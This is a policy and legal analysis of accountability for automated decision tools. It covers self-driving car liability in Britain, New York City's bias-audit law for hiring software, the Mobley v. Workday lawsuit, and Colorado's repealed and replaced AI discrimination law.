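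While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* identifies the authorised company as mainly responsible for such offences. But the person becomes responsible again if the car prompts them to take over and gives them enough time to do so.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires a car's insurer to compensate the victims, including the person in the driver's seat, if the car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the software's developer. Injured people therefore avoid the kind of case that Benavides's family had to fight, and any dispute about defective software is left to an insurer that has lawyers, engineers and data from other crashes. The insurer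 may refuse to cover an owner's own injuries if the owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

McGee would probably not have had the immunity. Autopilot required him to watch the road, so under British law he would have remained the driver. The Act will also make it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think the car can drive itself.

Another offence targets the kind of conduct that ended Cruise's business. An authorised company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds information it should disclose, can be prosecuted, and so can the senior managers responsible. The penalties are heavier if the concealed risk later kills or seriously injures someone.

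Most of this is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). Companies can therefore apply for permits to run robotaxi services in Britain before the rules on authorisation and immunity take effect.

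## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of the supermarket chain's ranking tool would do its own assessment. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, instead lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

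### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

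Suppose an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and references 30% each. The law covers the tool, but it would no longer cover the same software if the employer cut the score to 30% and raised experience to 40%.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, sets out further limits in a list of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Screening applicants counts as an employment decision, so the law covers a tool that only decides who gets an interview. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

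Employers must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool and list the qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability. Applicants who don't qualify for an accommodation have no right to have a person review them instead.

### Who audits, and with whose data

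The employer must make sure that an audit takes place, though the vendor may arrange one for its customers. The city doesn't approve auditors. An auditor isn't independent if it works for the employer or vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

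Auditors normally use records of the tool's past results for real candidates. An employer can rely on pooled records from several employers if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, and the city sets no standard for that data. Auditors may not guess anyone's race or sex, so the calculations leave out applicants who didn't state theirs.

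The audit only has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Black women. A tool that shortlists people over fifty half as often as younger applicants could therefore show no disparities in its audit.

An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. Applicants can't sue under the law.

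### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 120 of 800 women (15%). The impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, 40 more women would have advanced.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may prompt an investigation. Investigators also consider whether chance could explain the gap. With these numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time. If the tool had selected 20 of 100 men and 12 of 80 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 38% of the time.

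Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. DCWP defers to existing discrimination laws on what the employer must do about a bad result. This makes some sense, because a low ratio isn't enough to show that the employer broke those laws, since the tool may select people who do the job better.

When a tool produces scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of the auditing company Holistic AI, argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But the 20 highest scorers might all be men,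 in which case an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

### How pooled data and small groups hide a disparity

Suppose the supermarket chain and an insurer use the same tool and pool their records for an audit.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | 80 of 400 (20%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Insurer | 150 of 600 (25%) | 174 of 600 (29%) | 0.86 |
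| Pooled | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 222 of 1,000 (22.2%) | 0.97 |

The supermarket can publish 0.97 even though the tool selects women for the supermarket's jobs at little more than half the rate of men. The same thing can happen within one company if the tool favours women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real data. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio was below 0.8.

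The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position separately. The company had tried to remove bias from every model, but among positions with enough data, about 11% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that chance was unlikely to explain. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most successful group wherever it disadvantaged them, about 41,000 more applications would have advanced.

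About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers couldn't check whether the people recommended were better at the job. Results for individual positions are also noisier than pooled ones. Almost 18% of positions appeared to disadvantage Black applicants before the researchers corrected for hundreds of comparisons. But an auditor could publish both the pooled ratio and a ratio for each job with enough applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, notes that American employment law already treats each position separately.

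Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose 150 of 10,000 applicants are Native American, and the tool selects 8% of them (12 people) but 20% of the most-selected group. The ratio is 0.4 and the gap is far too large to be chance, yet the auditor can omit it. In an audit of 500 people, however, the auditor must include a group of ten, even though a single selection could change its ratio substantially. A minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. Bommasani and colleagues used 30, following federal guidance.

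Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly for indigenous groups.

### How many employers published an audit

About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Wright and colleagues searched more systematically in October and November 2023, when they had 155 students look through the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The search and follow-up emails to employers turned up 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

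The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for shops or warehouses. A missing audit also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

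Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation involved in the interviews, found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that enforcement of the law over its first two years was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP.

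DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including proper routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

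### Why so few?

One explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said it didn't cover them. Some may have been right, but an outsider can't check without knowing how much weight managers give the software's score.

Another is that publishing a bad result increases the risk of a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but nobody outside the company knows why.

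An employer with a bad audit has a financial reason to hide it. If hiding it carries a 1% chance of paying the maximum penalty of $547,500, the expected penalty is $5,475 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes the Trump administration's attacks on disparate impact claims. Those attacks may have weakened the threat from federal regulators, but rejected applicants can still sue, and a published audit could help them.

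Enforcement also relies on complaints. DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received, but an applicant who received no notice may not know that a tool exists. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the agency when they published their study in 2024.

These explanations reinforce one another, but employers' discretion seems the most important. A company that fears a lawsuit can use it as a lawful-sounding reason not to publish, and it also makes complaints hard to prove. Better complaint handling alone would therefore change little. Investigators would also need to see how employers use the scores, so the promised demonstrations matter.

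Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also recommend a central register of audits and suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Another option would be to bar courts from using published audits as evidence against employers. Employers would then probably publish more audits, but applicants whom the tools had wrongly rejected would lose that evidence.

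### The case for the law

Even so, the law created work for algorithm auditors and made them develop methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria that auditors can use for audits under the law. Publication also let outsiders examine the audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed published audits in *Auditing the Audits*.

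Wright and colleagues think the law may help mainly by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Dropping the software reduces discrimination only if the people who replace it are fairer, and the law does not require employers to audit those people.

This defence is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that applicants are better off. An auditing practice can exist while most employers avoid it, and the audits that employers choose to publish probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

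### Changes in 2026

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of fines under Local Law 144 or amendments to it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been commissioner of the enforcing agency for about ten months. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has increased the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

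Illinois has taken a more direct approach. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), its human rights law has, since January 2026, required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited discriminatory uses of it.

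## Mobley v. Workday: can the maker of hiring software be sued

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, in a federal court in California. New York City's audit law gives rejected applicants no right to sue, so a case like his has to rely on older federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability. Congress wrote those laws mainly for employers, so the court first had to decide whether they also cover a company that supplies the software. It has let much of the case go ahead, but as of early December 2026 it had not decided whether the software discriminates.

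### What the software does

Employers use Workday to post jobs, collect applications and send replies. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes an optional tool called Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to pick out the skills in a job posting and in an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The case now also covers two tools from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider.

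Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learn from an employer's existing staff and past preferences. If a company has mostly hired people in their twenties, such a tool could learn to favour applicants who resemble them. Workday denies this and says that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

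### Three theories about Workday's role

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) notes that Mobley had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. The judge let him file an amended complaint, which presented three legal theories. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported all three. Judge Lin ruled on 12 July 2024.

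| Theory | What it requires | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Employment agency | The company finds workers for employers | Dismissed, because screening applicants is not the same as finding them |
| Indirect employer | The company controls people's access to jobs with someone else | Left undecided, because the agent theory was enough |
| Agent of the employer | Employers have handed the company part of their own role in hiring | Allowed to proceed |

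Judge Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. She relied on the number of rejections and their timing, since some rejection emails arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

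### The agent argument

Judge Lin's reasoning has five premises:

1. The federal laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. An agent can be liable in its own right if an employer has delegated to it a task that employers traditionally perform. An appeals court had held this in *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984).
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are such tasks.
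4. Workday's customers allegedly delegate these tasks to its software, which recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.
5. The laws do not distinguish between delegating a task to a person and delegating it to software.

The fourth premise excludes most software companies. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removed everyone over forty, the employer would be liable but the company that made the spreadsheet software would not. The fourth premise is also a factual claim that Mobley still has to prove, because the judge had to assume at this stage that his allegations were true.

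Workday challenged the second premise by citing an earlier ruling that supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. Judge Lin replied that the earlier court wanted to protect individuals with limited means, and that this concern does not apply to a large company.

Another objection is that an agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but employers can't see how Workday's algorithms work. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. A client can't supervise a lawyer's professional judgement either, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Employers can switch off Workday's features, override them or cancel the contract.

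### Workday's reply: the employers decide

Workday defended itself in a 2025 brief by comparing its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, an off-the-shelf program that customers use as they like. Customers can turn the AI features on or off and ignore their output, and a person can still read every application. The software automatically rejects applicants only under conditions the customer has set, such as an applicant's refusal to relocate, and Workday says this function involves no AI.

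This could explain a rejection that arrives at two in the morning, so the timing of the emails is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reply is less convincing about ratings. A recruiter with 600 applications and one afternoon may open only those marked "strong", and an applicant marked "low" will then not be considered, even though nobody has formally rejected her. Judge Lin similarly wrote in 2025 that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically.

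Workday's emphasis on its customers' control over the software also works against the company, because the more control they have, the easier it is to show that Workday acts as their agent.

When hiring software makes recommendations, Chang would ask how often recruiters depart from them, and would treat the vendor as the employer's agent if they almost never do. This test seems sensible, but under it Workday could be an agent of one employer and not of another that uses the same product, which would make it harder for applicants to sue as a group.

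### What the 2025 order decided

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which is like a class action except that people have to opt in. It was open to anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". In later orders she included people assessed by the HiredScore tools and approved a plan for notifying applicants.

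Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people with different qualifications who had applied to different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes a filing in which Workday said that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software during the period. The figure covers rejections for any reason, including those by human recruiters, so it does not measure how many people the AI rejected.

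Workday also pointed out that the four other applicants who had joined by then all admitted applying for jobs they were not qualified for. One of them had applied to Target through Workday and gotten the job.

Judge Lin held that these differences did not matter yet. All the applicants were asking whether Workday's system puts people over forty at a disadvantage, and evidence about the system could answer that question for everyone. The injury they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms, so they did not need to show at this point that they would have been hired.

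The only legal effect of preliminary approval is that the court notifies people who might want to join. The standard for approval is low, and Judge Lin refused to weigh Workday's evidence against Mobley's before both sides had finished collecting it. She did not decide whether the tools disadvantage older people, whether Workday is in fact an agent, or whether the group should stay together until trial.

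### The dispute in late 2026

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Judge Lin to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which the court will hear on 9 March 2027.

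Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It says that 112 of the employers named in their statements had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

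Comparing the two groups of employers is the right kind of test, but applicants' own accounts are too crude for it because most applications fail at any employer. Suppose that employers with the feature switched off interview 15% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones, while those with it switched on interview 15% and 9%. In both groups, more than 85% of older applicants would report rejection or silence, even though the feature might be denying interviews to about a third of those who would otherwise get them. Only records of who applied, how old they were and who advanced could reveal the difference. The lack of data on age is therefore a more serious problem for the plaintiffs.

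### How applicants prove disparate impact

Title VII, the federal law that covers race and sex discrimination at work, divides a disparate impact case into steps, and the burden of proof moves between the two sides. Whether a tool that nobody can explain helps the plaintiff or the defendant depends on the step.

| Step | Who must prove it | Effect of an opaque tool |
|---|---|---|
| A specific practice | Applicant | Hurts the applicant at first, but she may challenge the whole process if its parts can't be separated |
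| A disparity caused by that practice | Applicant | Usually hurts the applicant, who lacks the data |
| The practice is related to the job and necessary for the business | Employer or its agent | Hurts the defence |
| A less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to use | Applicant | Hurts the applicant, who can't test other versions |

At the first step, an applicant who complains that a company hires too few older people or women has to identify what causes the gap, such as a test or a rating. A company can't excuse a discriminatory early stage by balancing its final results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written exam that had blocked their promotion, even though the employer went on to promote a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones.

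The second step needs statistics, such as the impact ratios in New York's audits, and evidence that chance does not explain the gap. Mobley's own record was enough to start a lawsuit but would prove little at trial. If each application had a 5% chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be about 0.6%. If the chance were 2%, it would be 13%. Millions of people apply through Workday, so many would have such a record through bad luck.

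This step could be easier with software than with human recruiters, because software can record every score and a court-appointed expert could run the same résumé through it twice. But Workday says its customers hold the applicants' data, so the plaintiffs may need records from hundreds of companies they have not sued.

The third step favours an applicant facing an opaque tool. An employer can defend a test by showing that people who score well on it do the job better. This is hard if the employer doesn't know what the score measures, and a vendor that sells one product for thousands of jobs may have studied only a few of them.

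At the fourth step, the applicant needs to find another method that serves the employer about as well with a smaller disparity. For an AI tool, this could be the same model without one of its inputs, such as gaps in employment. Her expert would need access to the model to show that the alternative works.

Age cases are easier to defend because, under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a better alternative existed. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the Act does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Those rulings don't bind courts in California, and Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument for the same reading. Workday asked in March 2026 for permission to appeal immediately. If a higher court agreed with Workday, the age collective would lose its legal basis.

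Applicants who win might also receive less than the size of the case suggests. In disparate impact cases, Title VII allows back pay and court orders, but not damages for distress or punitive damages. If 500 people applied for one vacancy, only one salary is at stake, and a court might have to divide it among everyone who could have got the job.

### A bias test as defence and as evidence

If a vendor tests its tool before release and finds that it advances men and women at the same rate, the vendor could use the result at the second step to dispute that any disparity exists. The strength of that defence would depend on which traits and which version of the tool were tested. A New York bias audit would not help in an age case, and a test of last year's version may be weak evidence about the current one.

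If the test finds a disparity, the plaintiffs will want the results as evidence for the second step. If the vendor compared several versions and released one of the more biased ones, the plaintiffs could also point to a less biased version as the alternative they need at the fourth step. Companies often run such tests through their lawyers to keep the results confidential, but they generally have to give up that confidentiality to rely on the results in court. Workday has said publicly that it tests its products rigorously, which gives the plaintiffs a reason to request the results.

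A vendor that finds a problem faces less legal risk if it fixes the tool before anyone uses it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighters had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against those who had done well, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. An employer that discards a ranking after seeing who came top runs a similar risk.

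### Two cases that ended in payment

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of the rent. The landlord's screening company, SafeRent, gave her a low score and she was turned down. She and others sued, arguing that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher. SafeRent replied, as Workday does, that its customers make the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed. The plaintiffs didn't have to show that SafeRent was the landlord's agent, because the Fair Housing Act bans anyone from making a home unavailable for a discriminatory reason.

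SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million, including the plaintiffs' legal fees. For five years it must not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation has validated the score for such applicants. The lawsuit led to a requirement for third-party assessment that no legislature had imposed.

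Earnest, a student loan company, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General in July 2025. The Attorney General alleged that its lending model penalised applicants from colleges with higher average default rates, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and, according to the Attorney General, had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

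Earnest paid the state $2.5 million without admitting liability. It also agreed to set up a system for overseeing its models, test them for unfair results, keep records and report to the Attorney General. Earnest was a simpler target than Workday because it used its own model to make its own loans, so nobody could dispute who had made the lending decisions. The Attorney General can also demand documents before filing a lawsuit, whereas Mobley had to get past a motion to dismiss with little more than his rejection emails.

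Neither settlement creates a precedent, and neither sum would trouble a company of Workday's size. The changes to the products probably matter more.

### Federal retreat and California's regulations

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declares a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts" and tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The EEOC had already taken down its guidance on AI in hiring that January. In September it told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Department of Justice repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

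An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Workday has argued that the courts' protection of older applicants depended on deference to the EEOC, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Chang replies that the agent theory has always rested on the words of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not on the EEOC. Chang seems right about agency, but that doesn't settle whether the age law covers applicants.

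By contrast, California employment regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. They define an agent as anyone who performs a function traditionally performed by employers on an employer's behalf, including through such a system. This definition closely follows Judge Lin's reasoning. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, so applicants who sue should have more evidence than Mobley did.

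The regulations do not require a bias test, but they make testing relevant to a claim or a defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the test was, what it found and what the company did about it. Careful testing and fixing the problems it found would help a company, and a company that never tested would have to explain why.

These rules may matter outside California. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss California-law claims by applicants who lived and sought jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. She also let Mobley pursue a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to rate applicants lower. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

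### What applicants can still do

A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact case under federal law. She first has to file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Under Title VII, she can sue once the agency gives her a right-to-sue notice, even if it has declined to investigate. She may not learn that software ranked her until the filing deadline has passed. She also has to pay for statistical experts whom the government might once have supplied.

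She may also have claims under state law, and a state attorney general can act without her, as in Earnest's case.

Another group of applicants argues in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If a court agrees, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require employers to tell applicants about the reports and give them a chance to correct mistakes before rejecting them. The applicants' case doesn't rely on statistics because they would not have to prove that the software treated any group worse than another. But the Act would not stop a vendor from selling a tool that uses accurate information and still favours younger applicants.

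## Colorado's high-risk AI law, repealed before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk AI. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then repealed it about seven weeks before that date. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but does not require them to assess the software first. The EU has also postponed its assessment rules but has not repealed them.

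Both Colorado laws cover lending. Suppose a Denver mortgage company with 200 employees buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, and its loan officers nearly always follow the score. In a year it approves 1,400 of 2,000 white applicants (70%) and 245 of 500 Hispanic applicants (49%). The tool gives applicants lower scores for a short credit history, even if they have good incomes and few debts.

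### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

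The software company would have had to tell the mortgage company how it had tested the tool for discrimination before selling it, where the data came from and what the tool's limitations were. The mortgage company had more to do:

- run a programme for managing the risk of discrimination
- complete an impact assessment, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification
- review the tool each year to make sure it was not causing discrimination
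- tell applicants about the tool before making a decision
- give refused applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible

If either company discovered that the tool had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's Attorney General.

The mortgage company could do the assessment itself or hire an assessor, who did not have to be independent. The Attorney General could demand a copy, but the public could not get one through an open-records request. Under certain conditions, firms with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment. Banks were exempt if their regulators imposed equivalent rules.

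The impact assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination, but the act did not specify any measure or pass mark, so a vague assessment might have missed the gap in approval rates. The annual review was harder to do badly, because a company can hardly make sure its tool isn't discriminating without comparing results across ethnic groups. Federal law already requires most mortgage lenders to record applicants' ethnicity, so the lender could have made this comparison in an afternoon.

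### How the presumption linked assessment to liability

If the Attorney General had sued the mortgage company for failing to take reasonable care, the court would have presumed that the company had taken such care, provided it had carried out its duties under the act. The Attorney General could still have won by proving otherwise, for example by showing that the company did nothing after an assessment recorded the 21-point gap in approval rates.

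The presumption gave companies a financial reason to assess their tools, without giving them the near-immunity that makers of some medical devices get from premarket approval. It also gave them some certainty, since nobody knows in advance what a judge will consider reasonable care for a scoring tool. A separate defence protected a company that found a violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback and fixed it, if the company also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

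The act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it complied with a section that itself required reasonable care, which is circular if read literally. A court would probably have avoided the problem by looking only at the section's specific duties. The act also set no minimum quality for the assessment, so a superficial assessment might have been enough, although the Attorney General could have set stricter conditions through rules.

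Only the Attorney General could enforce the act, and the presumption applied only in enforcement cases. A refused applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law. In that suit, the mortgage company could offer its assessment as evidence but would not get the presumption.

### What stopped it

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Technology companies objected to its cost and its likely effect on innovation. Even Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, as quoted in xAI's lawsuit (xAI, 2026). Polis called a special session that month, but legislators agreed only to delay the act. StateScoop reports that a working group set up by the governor proposed a replacement in March 2026.

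On 9 April xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act. The federal government asked to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects the move to a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws.

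Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department then jointly asked the court for a pause, which it granted on 27 April. The order also temporarily kept Weiser from enforcing the act. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

### The arguments over the 2024 act

The act's supporters presented its requirements as modest. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a statement from Manny for Colorado, calls them "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability".

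xAI argued that the First Amendment protects the building of an AI model as an "expressive act", and that complying would mean changing its training data and instructions to suit the state's views (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists three further claims: that the act regulated companies outside Colorado, that key provisions were too vague, and that it denied people equal protection.

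The free-speech argument seems weak for a mortgage score, which works more like a lending decision than an opinion. It is stronger for a general chatbot, but the act limited a developer's duty of care to uses the developer intended and contracted for. xAI could have avoided most of the burden by not selling Grok for decisions about loans or jobs.

The Justice Department focused on equal protection. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and that the act exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". However, the act covered only "unlawful" impact, and federal law has restricted disparate impact in hiring for decades. The second objection is more serious, because the act did exempt AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and so treated some uses of race more leniently than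 others. But a court could have struck out that exemption and kept the rest.

The case paused 18 days after it began, before any court had ruled on these arguments.

### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision in much the same areas as the earlier law, except legal services. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments (Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, argued that people refused a job or a home by automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework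 on Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

**Documentation.** The software company must describe the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data to the mortgage company, and explain how to use and monitor the tool. It must also give notice of updates likely to affect the results. It no longer has to explain how it tested for discrimination. The 2024 act covered known or reasonably foreseeable risks, but the new one covers only known risks, so a developer that has never compared results by ethnicity may have nothing to disclose.

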